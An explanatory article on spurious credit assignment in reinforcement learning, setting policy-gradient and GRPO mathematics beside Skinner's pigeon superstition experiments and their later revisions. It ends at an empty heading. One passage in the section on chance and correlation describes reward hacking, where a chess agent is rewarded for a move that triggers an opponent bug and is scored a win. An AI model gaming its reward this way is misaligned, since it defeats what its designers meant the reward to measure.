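# Spurious credit and superstitious habits in reinforcement learning

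## Rewards, returns and the problem of assigning credit

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment and receives numerical rewards. A learning rule adjusts the agent so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. Engineers use the method for board games, video games and robots, and it is now a standard stage in training large language models.

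A rule that strengthens whatever the agent was doing when the reward arrived usually also strengthens something that did nothing to earn the reward. An action or internal computation of this kind is an incidental behaviour, and the strengthening it gets is spurious credit. The comparison with superstition comes from the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who in 1948 described the rituals of pigeons that received food at fixed intervals regardless of what they did.

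A program could learn chess by playing whole games of fifty moves, with a reward of 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and nothing before the end (draws are ignored here). Its policy is the rule, here a neural network, that gives the probability of each legal move in each position. One complete game is a rollout, or sampled attempt at the task. The return is the total reward that follows a decision, so every move in a won game has a return of 1. Many systems also discount delayed rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99 per move, the first move of a won game has a return of about 0.61 and the last a return of 1. Discounting therefore reduces a move's credit according to how early it came, regardless of how much it helped.

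Credit assignment is the problem of working out which of the fifty moves to strengthen. In *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023) trace it to Marvin Minsky, who asked in 1961 how to divide the credit for a success among the many decisions behind it. They illustrate the problem with a toy task in which the agent's first choice alone determines whether it gets the reward. After a good first choice, every later action is optimal because the agent gets the full reward whatever it does, but none of those later actions contributed to the reward.

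Suppose that at move 12 the chess program pushed the pawn in front of its rook, a move with no bearing on the result, and went on to win. The learning rule determines how much credit that move gets.

### The policy-gradient update

The classic rule is REINFORCE, from Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*. It is a policy gradient, an update that makes sampled actions more or less likely in proportion to the return that followed. In present-day notation, one game changes the network's weights θ by

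$$\Delta\theta = \alpha \sum_{t=1}^{50} (R - b)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here π(a|s) is the probability the policy gave to the move it played in that position. The gradient of its logarithm is the direction to shift the weights to make that move more likely. R is the return, α is a small number called the learning rate, and b is the baseline, a reference level such as the average result of other games. The difference R − b, called the advantage, is how much better this game went than the reference level.

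When the game ends, the algorithm shifts the weights to make each of the fifty moves more likely if the game went better than usual, and less likely if it went worse. The same multiplier, R − b, applies to every move. Williams describes this version of the algorithm as "spreading credit or blame uniformly over all past times", and gives that as a reason why it learns so slowly.

Suppose the program wins 60% of its games from that position, so the baseline is 0.6. A win then has an advantage of +0.4 and a loss has an advantage of −0.6. Suppose also that the policy gave the pawn push a probability of 20%, controlled by a single adjustable number on the logistic scale. With a learning rate of 0.1, a win raises that probability to about 20.5% and a loss lowers it to about 19.2%.

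Neither change is justified. The exact advantage of a move is the expected return after playing it minus the expected return from the position before it, and this is zero for a move that doesn't change the chance of winning. The update instead uses an estimate from one game, +0.4 or −0.6, and spurious credit comes from the difference between that estimate and the true advantage.

With no baseline (b = 0), a loss in this game changes nothing and a win strengthens all fifty moves, including the bad ones. Williams's proof that updates point, on average, towards higher expected reward holds for any baseline that does not depend on the move chosen, so it doesn't help in choosing one. In experiments, however, a baseline that tracked recent results made learning much faster and sometimes changed the network's final behaviour.

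Language models have the same problem on a larger scale. A model writes its answer as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words), each token counts as an action, and a grader scores the finished answer. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which samples a group of answers to the same prompt and gives each answer an advantage equal to its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token in an answer receives that same advantage, whether it belongs to the step that solved the problem or to a detour the model later abandoned.

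If two answers out of eight are correct, each token of the correct ones gets about +1.73 and each token of the others about −0.58. If all eight get the same score, the advantages are zero and that prompt yields no learning signal, as *VeriGate* (2026) points out. GRPO also caps the size of each update and penalises drift from a reference model, but neither divides credit more finely within an answer. *DeepSeekMath* explored a variant that scores each reasoning step, but it needs a second model to judge the steps.

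The episodes are also far longer than a chess game. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, reports that answers run from about 500 tokens for easy mathematics to more than 30,000 for hard competition problems. Models that work as agents call tools over many turns, and in one software-engineering set-up they averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per attempt. When such an attempt fails, a wrong tool call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as the dozens of correct actions after it, and a pointless call in a successful attempt gets the same boost as the decisive one.

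Value-based methods instead learn to estimate the return to expect from each action in each situation, called the action value, and the policy mostly picks the action with the highest estimate. Spurious credit here makes an estimate wrong. After a few lucky wins, the estimate for the pawn push is too high, and the program keeps playing the move until further games correct it. Many of these methods use temporal-difference learning, which adjusts an estimate towards later estimates without waiting for the final result, so errors can spread from one position to another. Pignatelli and colleagues observe that action values measure a statistical correlation between actions and outcomes. A measure of causal influence would be more reliable when circumstances change, but it is much harder to learn from experience. Some methods combine the two approaches. PPO, on which GRPO is based, uses a learned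 value estimate to compute its advantages. GRPO omits this estimate, largely because the extra network was typically about as big as the model being trained.

### Where the noise comes from

Returns vary from one attempt to the next even when the policy stays the same. Williams identifies three possible sources of this randomness: the situation the environment presents, the network's output, and the reward for that output.

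Even chess, which has no dice, involves some chance, because the draw decides who plays White and against whom. Agents that use tools face far more of it, since their next observation depends on whether a web page loads or a command runs.

The agent's own sampling is an easily overlooked source of noise. A policy assigns probabilities to moves and the program samples from them, so the same policy may play a winning combination at move 30 in one game and blunder there in the next. A pawn push at move 12 then gets credit for the combination in the first game and blame for the blunder in the second. This noise would remain even with a perfectly predictable environment and a perfect grader, and it is often the main source of noise when a model answers a mathematics question.

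Opponents also make returns vary. If an opponent leaves a queen undefended and the program wins as a result, all fifty of the program's moves receive credit. Opponents may also be learning, which makes the chance of winning drift over time. Williams's analysis assumes that the environment's probabilities stay fixed.

Rewards can also be wrong because the grader is faulty. A chess result is easy to score, but an essay or a piece of software is not. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, list the usual weaknesses: software tests that cover few unusual cases, imperfect labels from people or other models, and AI judges that are erratic and open to exploitation. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained models to write code under several patterns of grading error and concluded that the overall error rate alone does not characterise the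 learning signal. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) raises a related objection to experiments that flip rewards at random: graders in practical use mostly follow fixed rules, so they make the same mistake every time. Unlike random noise, a repeatable error consistently rewards whatever triggers it, so an agent can learn to trigger it.

### Chance, correlation and reward hacking

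Suppose that after long training the chess program pushes its rook's pawn at move 12 in nearly every game. Several training histories could have produced this habit, and the remedy depends on which one did.

The push may have coincided with wins by chance. In that case, the program played it early in training during a run of games that it won for other reasons, the updates raised the push's probability, and nothing has lowered it since. This is superstitious reinforcement, meaning spurious credit due to chance alone. In new games played with the policy held fixed, the push would not be correlated with winning.

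The push may also really accompany victory without helping to cause it. Suppose the program wins when it brings its knights and bishops out early, and doing so tends to leave it a spare move at move 12, which it uses to push the pawn. Wins reinforce early development, so the program develops its pieces early more often and pushes the pawn more often as well. Playing more games does not remove this correlation, because it is real. A trait that grows or shrinks in this way is a hitchhiking trait, a term that follows *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026).

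The first demonstration uses a toy model with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. A hidden quality of the action determines the reward. Actions also have a separate trait that is not part of the reward function, but the experimenters could set how strongly it correlated with quality. Training with GRPO increased the trait when the correlation was positive and decreased it when the correlation was negative, although the reward function was the same throughout.

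Soubki and colleagues also give an example from nature, the male long-tailed widowbird, which grows tail feathers about half a metre long. They treat the tail as a sign of fitness that does not itself produce more surviving descendants. But in the 1982 field experiment they cite, males with extra feathers glued to their tails had higher mating success. So whether a behaviour is incidental depends on what the reward measures. The tail does cause mating success, and it counts as incidental only if the reward is surviving descendants.

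In the third possible history, the pawn push causes wins in a way the designers did not intend, which is called reward hacking. Perhaps the move triggers a bug in the opponent's software, the opponent runs out of time, and the scoring code records a win. The credit is correct, but the reward measures the wrong thing. Better credit assignment would therefore make matters worse, because it would single out the push and strengthen it faster. In the cases of chance and correlation, better credit assignment generally helps, so the term "spurious credit" covers those two cases and excludes reward hacking.

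In chess, we can test directly whether the push causes reward by playing on from the position at move 12 many times, with the push in half the games and another move in the rest, and comparing the win rates. If the rates match, the credit was spurious. If the push wins more often, it does cause reward, and deciding whether it is a hack or a good move requires a judgement about what the designers wanted. Zhang says that for this kind of comparison to be sound, both branches must start from the same restored state and continue under the same policy, grader and sources of chance.

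Records of past play are a much weaker guide. Zhang proves that a text history of actions and rewards can be insufficient to determine even whether an action's credit is positive or negative. Suppose something absent from the record decides, with even odds, whether the program pushes the pawn, and every recorded game is a win. Pushing could then raise the average result by a half or lower it by a half, and the record would fit both equally well, because nobody has seen what the other move would have done in the same circumstances. Ordinary training learns from records of this kind and rarely replays a position both ways.

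In the chance case, gains and losses still cancel on average. If the program wins 60% of the time with or without the push, the push gains in proportion to 0.4 in six games out of ten and loses in proportion to 0.6 in the other four. But this doesn't guarantee that they cancel in any one training run. Williams also reports that the simplest version of the algorithm, with two actions and no baseline, always settles permanently on one action, with some chance that it is the worse one. This leaves open whether accidental gains disappear over a long training run or leave stable habits.

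## Skinner's pigeons and the later experiments that revised them

Psychologists asked whether accidental rewards leave stable habits long before engineers trained neural networks by trial and error. For his 1948 paper *'Superstition' in the Pigeon*, Skinner reduced pigeons to 75% of their well-fed weight and put each one in a cage for a few minutes a day. A clock swung a food hopper into reach for five seconds at regular intervals, typically every 15 seconds, whatever the bird was doing.

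Six of the eight birds developed habits so distinct that two observers agreed perfectly when counting them. One bird turned counter-clockwise two or three times between feedings. Another repeatedly thrust its head into an upper corner of the cage, and a third tossed its head as if lifting an invisible bar. Two swung their heads and bodies like pendulums, and one made brushing movements towards the floor without touching it. Skinner had not seen any of these acts at noticeable strength before the regular feedings began.

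Skinner explained the behavior as a feedback loop. If the food hopper happens to arrive while a bird is turning left, the food strengthens that movement, and the bird turns left more often. The next hopper is then more likely to arrive during a left turn, which strengthens the habit again. Left turns that aren't followed by food weaken the habit, so the loop takes hold only if a second coincidence occurs before this weakening has undone the effect of the first.

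Skinner found that a 15-second interval between feedings was very effective at producing superstitious habits, and a one-minute interval much less so. Soon after eating, a pigeon is usually near the hopper doing one of a few standard things, so a second feeding that comes quickly will probably follow the same act as the first. A long interval also leaves time for the pigeon to repeat the act many times without reward.

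Once a habit had formed, it could survive longer gaps between feedings and even the end of feeding. One bird, fed once a minute, began with a sharp movement of the head to the left, which drifted over many hours into a hop from the right foot to the left. When Skinner stopped the feeding, the bird made more than 10,000 responses before it almost stopped hopping. This fading of a learned behaviour once reward stops is called extinction. The hop returned when feeding resumed, but after a second extinction the bird took up walking around the cage instead, and the hop never reappeared. Skinner compared these habits to the rituals of card players who want to change their luck.

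### Closer observation of the birds

If chance determines which act the food first follows, different birds should develop different habits. Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, repeated the procedure with much more systematic records. Four of their six pigeons received two seconds of grain regardless of behaviour, either every 12 seconds or at irregular intervals averaging about 8 seconds, with 64 feedings a day. An observer recorded 16 kinds of behaviour and when in the interval each occurred. Two of these four birds later had to peck a lit key for their food, and the remaining two of the six had to do so from the start.

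Behaviour between feedings fell into two classes. Interim activities, such as turning, flapping the wings or pecking the floor, varied from bird to bird and filled the early part of the interval, when food never came. The terminal response came later and usually continued until the food arrived. On the 12-second schedule it began six to eight seconds after the previous feeding. All four birds eventually settled on the same terminal response, pecking the wall around the food opening. Requiring a peck for food changed the overall pattern very little.

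The way the birds came to peck is even harder to reconcile with Skinner's loop. In the early sessions, three of the four mostly kept their heads in the food opening, so food followed that behaviour more often than any other. Steele (2019), in *Superstition Experiment (Staddon and Simmelhag 1971)*, describes Bird 49, which spent over 90% of the last two seconds before food in this position for its first seven sessions. By then, food had arrived roughly 400 times with its head in the opening. In the eighth session it abruptly began pecking the wall, which it had not done in any earlier session. If coincidence with food determined the habit, the bird should have kept putting its head in the opening.

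Staddon and Simmelhag favoured a different mechanism for most of the birds. Food makes pigeons peck, and when food comes at regular intervals, the time since the last feeding becomes a signal that more is due. The signal then produces pecking by itself, much as a signal for food made Pavlov's dogs salivate. Psychologists call this stimulus substitution. Staddon and Simmelhag did not think it explained every case, partly because other laboratories had seen long-lasting habits that did not involve pecking.

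Independent experiments showed that pigeons peck at signals for food even when they don't need to peck to get it. *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment in which Brown and Jenkins lit a key shortly before each delivery of grain. Pecking the key made no difference to the grain, yet 68 of 70 pigeons pecked it at some point in 160 trials. Accidental reinforcement could still explain this result, since grain did follow the pecks. But in a 1969 experiment that Staddon and Simmelhag cite, pigeons went on pecking even when each peck turned off the light and cancelled the food. Accidental reinforcement can't explain why they continued, because the pecks prevented the food that would have reinforced them.

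Timberlake and Lucas (1985), in *The Basis of Superstitious Behavior*, agreed that the behaviour was largely built in but doubted that pecking was central. They ran nine experiments, most of them with four pigeons and with food every 15 seconds. In the first, all the birds did nearly the same thing and none pecked the wall. They often circled away from the hopper after eating, then returned to the hopper wall, where they stepped from side to side, bobbed their heads, swung their necks and bumped the wall with their breasts. This pattern appeared within the first two sessions and included the pendulum motion and something like the hop, which Skinner had reported as habits of separate birds.

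Several of the other experiments tested the loop directly. Timberlake and Lucas spent three days training two pigeons to peck the wall and two to turn in circles, then switched them to food that came regardless of what they did. Conditions were now ideal for Skinner's loop, because each bird had a frequent behaviour that food was bound to follow from time to time. The trained behaviours declined quickly, and the usual stepping and bobbing at the wall replaced them.

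They also repeated Skinner's extinction test. After 12 sessions without food, their birds stood almost motionless. When food returned, so did the same behaviour at the wall, whereas an accidental habit should have had a good chance of being a new one. (Skinner's own bird is ambiguous on this point, since its hop returned after the first extinction and disappeared only after the second.)

Finally, Timberlake and Lucas made the food depend on behaviour. Rewarding birds for staying near the hopper did not consistently increase the time they spent there. In another group, staying near the hopper cancelled the food, yet all four birds still began stepping and bobbing at the wall. One persisted. The other three did this less as training went on and instead circled or stood to one side, as other pigeons had done without the penalty. Making food depend on behaviour therefore changed which of the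 birds' existing patterns appeared, but did not produce arbitrary new ones.

Timberlake and Lucas concluded that Skinner was wrong about how the habits arise, and that regular feeding triggers parts of the pigeon's natural food-seeking behaviour. When they moved the hopper to the middle of the floor, two of the four birds circled it with their heads down, as pigeons do when they look for seeds on the ground. However, most of their birds were older females of a single strain, so they would have been more alike than a random set of pigeons. Four birds of another strain varied more, and one pecked persistently, although earlier training with a floor hopper may explain some of that variation.

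In *Superstition revisited*, Fernandez and Timberlake (2020) compared bird species to test Skinner's account against the idea that the birds were showing built-in feeding behaviour. Ring-necked doves, close relatives of pigeons, behaved similarly to them. Chickens on the same schedules did almost nothing but scratch and peck at the floor, as their wild counterparts do when looking for food. Behaviour produced by accidental reinforcement should not differ by species in this way.

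### The case for Skinner's account

Skinner stood by his original observation. In a passage from the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Upon Further Reflection. Chapter 11*, he wrote that he was "quite sure" of it and had often repeated it as a lecture demonstration, each time getting a ritual that nobody could have predicted. Both sides may have seen what they reported. Timberlake and Lucas suggest that Skinner watched his birds early in training, when behaviour may be more varied, and that he picked out individual movements without recording when in the interval they happened. Steele adds that the 1948 paper does not give the number of sessions, the method of identifying responses or how closely each response preceded the food, so nobody can check whether food really followed the acts that became more frequent.

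Skinner also argued, more generally, that an animal that can learn from a single reward is open to accidental reinforcement, because the act before the reward need not have produced it. The B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Contingencies of Reinforcement. Chapter 6* quotes him on this. The argument seems right, but it establishes only that accidental strengthening is possible, not that it is strong enough to decide what the animal ends up doing.

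Richard Herrnstein's evidence concerned a narrower claim, that chance can keep an existing habit going. In work published in 1966, pigeons that had earned food by pecking a key kept pecking after the food stopped depending on it, though at a lower rate. Herrnstein thought the birds already pecked so often that food kept following their pecks by accident. Timberlake and Lucas replied that their own two peck-trained birds had stopped pecking. They thought that longer training might make pecking dominant, and that pigeons are inclined to peck a lit key anyway.

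Later results have mostly gone against Herrnstein as well. In *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules*, Ingvarsson and Fernandez (2022) reviewed experiments that made the same switch from earned to free food. In many, key-pecking declined, often to almost nothing, even when food kept arriving at the old intervals. Several of the studies in which pecking continued used coloured or flashing lights, which can themselves provoke pecking when paired with food.

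Strong evidence from several laboratories supports built-in behaviour as a cause of these habits, while the effect of accidental reinforcement appears to be weak and hard to isolate. Reward can still affect built-in behaviour. Rats that receive food at intervals, for example, tend to drink heavily between pellets, and *Dynamic Interactions between Induction and Reinforcement in the Organization of Behavior* (2025) reports an experiment in which they drank more when the food depended on their licking.

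### People and monkeys

Laboratory experiments have also produced superstitious behaviour inconsistently in people. Ingvarsson and Fernandez describe an experiment in which Ono gave 20 students three levers and delivered rewards at times unrelated to what they did. Only three students developed consistent superstitious behaviour. In two later studies by Rey and colleagues, unearned rewards sometimes temporarily raised the rate of a response, but the effect did not recur when the same person repeated the procedure.

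Clinical practice provides a larger test of Skinner's loop. Therapists often treat harmful or disruptive behaviour by giving attention, food or breaks on a timed schedule, regardless of what the patient does. Some of these deliveries should follow the problem behaviour by chance, and if the loop were powerful, they would keep it going. Ingvarsson and Fernandez report that this rarely happens. A meta-analysis they cite found a large average reduction in problem behaviour, and the reduction often begins immediately.

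The human result closest to spurious credit comes from a task in which reward did depend on what people did. Catania and Cutts gave people two buttons, one of which earned rewards at intervals averaging 30 seconds while the other never earned anything. Most people pressed both. The useless presses disappeared when the experimenters imposed a delay between switching buttons and receiving a reward. A natural explanation is that a press on the useless button was often followed closely by a press on the good one and then by the reward, which reinforced both presses. Ingvarsson and Fernandez caution that the change of schedule may have influenced behaviour in other ways. Another problem with experiments on people is that participants can convince themselves of a theory of the task and then act on it.

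In *Superstitious learning of abstract order from random reinforcement*, Jin, Jensen and colleagues (2022) tested whether random rewards can produce something more elaborate than a repeated movement. They showed three rhesus macaques pairs of pictures and let them touch one picture in each pair. One set of five pictures had a hidden ranking, and touching the higher-ranked picture earned a reward. Another set of five had no ranking, and rewards came at random, about 75% of the time. After training on four pairs from each set, the monkeys saw all ten possible pairs.

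The monkeys treated the second set as if it had a ranking too. Their preferences were consistent, and preferences formed in training predicted their choices between pictures they had not seen together before. A simulated Q-learning agent, a simple value-based learner, also developed a ranking of the randomly rewarded pictures. Its ranking was about as strong as the monkeys' but carried over less well to new pairs. This may be the study's most useful result for machine-learning readers, because it shows that an ordinary learning rule can turn random rewards into orderly preferences.

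In a second version of the experiment, favoring some pictures over others reduced the monkeys' rewards. If a monkey chose the same picture again at the next opportunity, it was rewarded only 30% of the time. The chance rose to 51% if the picture had gone unchosen for one trial and to about 66% after two, so spreading choices evenly would have earned the most rewards. The simulated agent no longer formed a ranking, but all three monkeys still did, though more weakly. In two of them, the ranking carried over to new pairs.

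Despite the paper's title, the monkeys are not a clear case of superstitious reinforcement. With the random pictures, they were as likely to repeat a choice after a failure as after a reward. When the researchers fitted the Q-learning model to the costly version, the settings for two of the three monkeys made the agent's choices almost random, so past rewards explained very little of what those animals did. Chance rewards apparently did not produce the ranking.

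Jin and colleagues offer another possibility, that the monkeys expected every picture set to have an order. All three had practised on ordered sets for between a month and several years, and every session mixed ordered and random sets. The pigeons' starting tendencies came from evolution, and the monkeys' may have come from earlier training. In both cases, these tendencies seem to have mattered more than the accidents that followed.

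People given a similar task respond more to penalties for having preferences. *Learning of predictable rules mixed with random reinforcement in humans* (Jin, Jensen and colleagues, 2024) found that 40% of participants never learned the real ranking. Most of those who did also imposed a ranking on the random pictures. Many stopped when preferences were penalised, although about 35% of the learners kept a weaker ranking. Another experiment with people, *Superstitious Ordering Despite Discouragement*, used only a schedule that penalised preferences and still found significant rankings, which an optimised Q-learning agent could not explain.

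### What carries over to machines

Animals do give more credit to what they did shortly before a reward, and this is the part of Skinner's account that transfers best. In *Social Coordination Maintained by Progressive Delay of Coordination-Dependent Reinforcement* (2026), pairs of pigeons had to coordinate their responses to get food, and they did so less as the delay before the food grew. Discounting gives the chess program a similar bias towards recent moves, but GRPO has no such bias because it spreads credit evenly over the whole answer.

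Skinner's exact schedule would teach a GRPO-trained model nothing, because identical rewards cancel out within a group. His procedure resembles a policy gradient with no baseline. With a baseline, training can accidentally strengthen an incidental behaviour only if rewards vary between attempts for reasons unrelated to that behaviour.

Extinction can remove a reinforcement learning agent's superstitious habit only while the agent is still learning. A pigeon keeps learning after the food stops, and even the hopping bird eventually stopped hopping. Developers often fix a network's weights before releasing it, and after that, unrewarded repetitions cannot weaken a habit. Even during training, a policy gradient with no baseline has nothing like the weakening that Skinner thought would cancel the effect of an occasional coincidence.

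The birds' built-in repertoire corresponds most closely to the policy a machine has when reinforcement learning begins. A language model starts with strong tendencies from earlier training on text, and reinforcement learning can directly strengthen only what the model produces, so its habits should come mostly from behaviour that was already fairly common. A game-playing network that starts from random weights has no such repertoire, so early accidents may influence it more. The comparison is limited because food itself makes pigeons peck, which is why Bird 49 began pecking the wall without having been rewarded for it. A training reward does not prompt behaviour in this way and usually affects a network only through updates to its weights.

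The pigeon experiments also suggest a way to test whether a machine's habits come from accidents or from its starting tendencies. Researchers could train many copies of one starting model, changing only the random sampling, with rewards that vary but do not depend on behaviour. If accidents determine the habits, the copies should drift in different directions, as Skinner's birds seemed to. If starting tendencies determine them, the copies should converge on similar habits, and copies of a different starting model should converge on different ones, as the chickens did. The rewards must be independent of behaviour because ordinary rewards could also make the copies converge, by reinforcing any trait that accompanies success. Training a language model on random rewards comes close to this design.

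## How one noisy return strengthens everything in an episode

The credit and blame for the chess program's useless pawn push cancel exactly over all the games it might play. But the program plays only a few games before an update, so they almost never cancel exactly, and the remainder is spurious credit.

### Zero on average, random in every batch

A choice is irrelevant if the return has the same probability distribution whichever option the program takes. The advantage R − b then carries no information about which option it took, so the average push on the choice is a product of two separate averages:

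$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big] = \mathbb{E}[R-b \mid s]\;\cdot\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big] = 0$$

The last factor is zero because the probabilities of the options must add up to 1. If the policy plays the pawn push 20% of the time, the direction that favours it has a value of +0.8 in games with the push and −0.2 in games without it. The average is 0.2 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.

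The average advantage doesn't have to be zero for this to work. In a position that is already winning, a useless move usually gets positive credit. But any alternative would have got the same credit, and equal increases for every option cancel out. *Back to the Definition* (2026) splits the error of whole-episode credit into random scatter and a systematic part. When the reward comes only at the end, the systematic part is the value of the current position minus the baseline, and this difference is the same for every option.

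*Every Step Counts* (2026) and *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) both object that GRPO strengthens even the useless steps of a successful attempt. This is true of a single attempt, but Pernot and Retault (2026) prove in *Drowning in Routine* that the updates to a step average to zero over all attempts if the alternatives would have done equally well. Their proof requires the alternatives to have the same distribution of returns, not just the same mean, because GRPO divides by the spread of the group's rewards. GRPO could therefore consistently strengthen or weaken a choice that makes returns more variable without changing their average.

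In a finite batch of N episodes, the push on an irrelevant choice is random. Its typical size is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathbb{E}[(R-b)^2]}{N}}$$

so it grows with the spread of returns around the baseline and shrinks with the square root of the batch size.

### One real cause among fifty irrelevant choices

Suppose an episode contains 51 two-way choices. The correct option in one of them adds 1 point to the return, and the other 50 choices have no effect. The policy starts at even odds on every choice, and the return includes noise with a standard deviation of 2. The baseline is 0.5, the average return.

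The policy has a score for each option, and the difference between the two scores is the log-odds of choosing one over the other. At even odds, an episode with advantage A adds hA to the log-odds of every option taken, where h is the step size.

For the decisive choice, the right option has an average advantage of +0.5 and the wrong one −0.5. Weakening the wrong option raises the odds of the right one as much as strengthening the right one does, so the right option gains 0.5h per update on average.

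For an irrelevant choice, the advantage has a mean of zero and a variance of 2² + 0.5² = 4.25, so its standard deviation is about 2.06. Averaging over a batch of 16 episodes divides the standard deviation by four, so a typical irrelevant choice moves by about 0.52h in one direction or the other, which is as far as the real cause moves on average. The largest of 50 such moves is usually about 2.5 standard deviations, or 1.3h.

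| Change in log-odds | One batch of 16 | 100 batches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decisive choice | +0.5h, give or take 0.5h | +50h, give or take 5h |
| Typical irrelevant choice | 0.52h either way | 5h either way |
| Largest of the 50 irrelevant choices | 1.3h either way | 13h either way |

After one batch, nobody could identify the decisive choice from the size of the changes. About a third of the irrelevant choices have moved further than the decisive choice's average gain, and in about one batch in six the decisive choice moves the wrong way. After 100 updates it stands out, because its gains add up in proportion to the number of updates, while random pushes grow only with the square root of that number. With h = 0.01, the right option goes from 50% to about 62%. A typical irrelevant option ends up at about 51% or 49%, and the one that moved furthest at about 53% or 47%. These figures assume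 updates small enough to keep the odds near even. Over longer training, the pushes can change the policy enough to affect later pushes, as the next section describes.

A poor baseline makes the noise worse. If every episode's return were 10 points higher and the program used no baseline, the average push on an irrelevant choice would still be zero, but the typical size of the push in a batch of 16 would rise from 0.52h to about 2.7h.

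Larger batches reduce the noise slowly, since halving it takes four times as many episodes. They also help less if the engineer raises the step size to match. One batch of 1,600 episodes with a step of 100h gives the decisive choice 50h and a typical irrelevant choice about 5h, exactly as 100 batches of 16 with a step of h do. The ratio of the decisive choice's change to the irrelevant one's improves with more episodes in total. A larger batch at the same step size provides them but requires more computation per update.

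In this example, longer episodes push more irrelevant choices but don't push any single one harder, because each choice has its own scores. The combined random movement of all 50 (the square root of the sum of their squared movements) is about 3.6h per batch, compared with the decisive choice's 0.5h. In a neural network, the choices share weights, so random changes to one can disturb another. Chance also usually affects the return more in longer episodes.

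Pernot and Retault turn this into a general rule using what they call the decision density, the fraction of turns that can affect the return. They compare whole-episode credit with an ideal method that uses the true value of every situation and so gives irrelevant turns no credit. As irrelevant turns are added, the ideal method's advantage in signal-to-noise ratio grows in proportion to one over the square root of the density. Episode length therefore matters only through the number of irrelevant turns.

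They tested the rule with a small neural network in an artificial maze of doors, where they could set the density exactly. At one decisive turn in 51, the same density as in the example above, the ideal method had 17.4 times the signal-to-noise ratio of whole-episode credit. The gain in training speed was much smaller, with whole-episode credit needing about 2.1 times as many training steps. The speed test used estimated values instead of exact ones, which may partly explain the smaller gain. When every turn was decisive, the two methods took about the same number of steps. Pernot and Retault did not test language-model agents, and nobody has measured the decision density of real agent tasks.

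There is evidence that irrelevant steps are common in language models' solutions. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, estimated a model's chance of success before and after each step of its solutions to competition mathematics problems, and most steps changed it little or not at all. *ForkGRPO* (2026) made a similar measurement on diffusion language models, which fill in a text over several passes. About 1% to 5% of the segments in successful answers had lowered the chance of success, yet crediting the whole answer would have strengthened them. The opposite error, punishing a helpful segment because the answer failed, was more common.

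*Temporal GRPO* (2026) measured the damage such errors do in simulated robot tasks with several stages. It selected groups of attempts that had all completed the same early stages and differed only later. Updates with whole-episode credit made the robot worse at the early stages, while updates with separate credit for each stage left its performance on them almost unchanged. *Temporal GRPO* attributes the decline to the negative advantages of the failed attempts. The successful attempts in the same group should have had the opposite effect, so another factor may be that random changes to a working skill tend to make it worse.

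### Roller Champions

*Reinforcement Learning Agents for Ubisoft's Roller Champions* (Iskander, Alonso and colleagues, 2020) describes the problem in a commercial video game where two teams of three skaters must carry a ball past a series of checkpoints before they can score. To encourage teamwork, the developers gave all members of a team the same reward for progress and goals, and usually penalised the other team at the same time. A skater on the far side of the arena therefore got full credit for a teammate's goal.

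Iskander and colleagues wrote that this made the agents "susceptible to superstition", and they increased the batch size to prevent it. The calculation above supports this choice, because the other five skaters' actions are mostly noise to any one agent, and averaging over more play reduces that noise. But the team gives no batch sizes and reports no comparison with smaller batches, so the evidence that larger batches helped is the judgement of experienced engineers rather than a measurement.

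They also considered it essential to block actions that an agent could not perform at that moment, such as a move still on cooldown. Trying an unavailable action does nothing, but the attempt still shares in the credit or blame for whatever happens next. Blocking removes these irrelevant choices, whereas a larger batch only averages over them. Before the team added blocking, training was unstable, and agents trained with penalties eventually stopped acting at all.

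### Later rewards and learned critics

The easiest way to narrow credit is to ignore rewards that came before the action. Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, note that an action can only affect what comes after it, so standard policy gradients weight each action by the return from that point on. This adds no bias and takes almost no extra computation. If the noise in the 50-choice example arrived evenly over the episode and the real reward came at the end, the return for a choice halfway through would contain only half of the noise variance, and the choice's typical push would fall from 0.52h to about 0.38h.

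This changes nothing when the only reward comes at the end, as in chess or a mathematics answer. It also doesn't remove any of the luck that follows an action. Mesnard and colleagues show how serious that can be in a three-room game. The agent can pick up a key in the first room, collects up to ten apples in the second, and earns 1 point for opening a door in the third if it has the key. In the harder version, chance decides whether every apple in an episode is worth 1 point or 10. An agent that collects every apple therefore gets 10 or 100 points from them, and the decision to take the key gets credit for all those points. A standard agent with a learned critic needed about 3 billion steps in this version to reach an 80% chance of opening the door. When every apple was worth 1 point, the same kind of agent solved the task completely.

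A critic is a learned value estimate of the kind PPO uses. With a critic, an action's credit is the change in predicted return from before the action to after it, plus any reward received in between. If the predictions are right, the useless pawn push gets zero credit in every game, won or lost, so there is no noise to average out.

In practice the predictions can be poor. Kazemnejad and colleagues checked PPO's critic by running 256 fresh continuations from each step of a solution and counting how many succeeded. The critic looked well trained by a standard statistical measure. But when they gave it five possible next steps, for most of training it picked the best one about as often as random guessing would. Its errors also grew towards the end of a solution. They suspect that it had memorised typical openings and could not evaluate the more varied later steps.

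An inaccurate critic creates spurious credit of its own. If it overrates the situation that follows a harmless step, the step gets undeserved credit every time, and a larger batch does not remove the error. Pernot and Retault analyse only critic errors that are random and average out. Even these errors put noise back on irrelevant turns, and once their variance exceeds the decision density, adding more irrelevant turns no longer increases the critic's advantage. A critic also takes a lot of memory to train, which Kazemnejad and colleagues put at 112 gigabytes for a model with 7 billion parameters.

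### Hindsight and counterfactual credit

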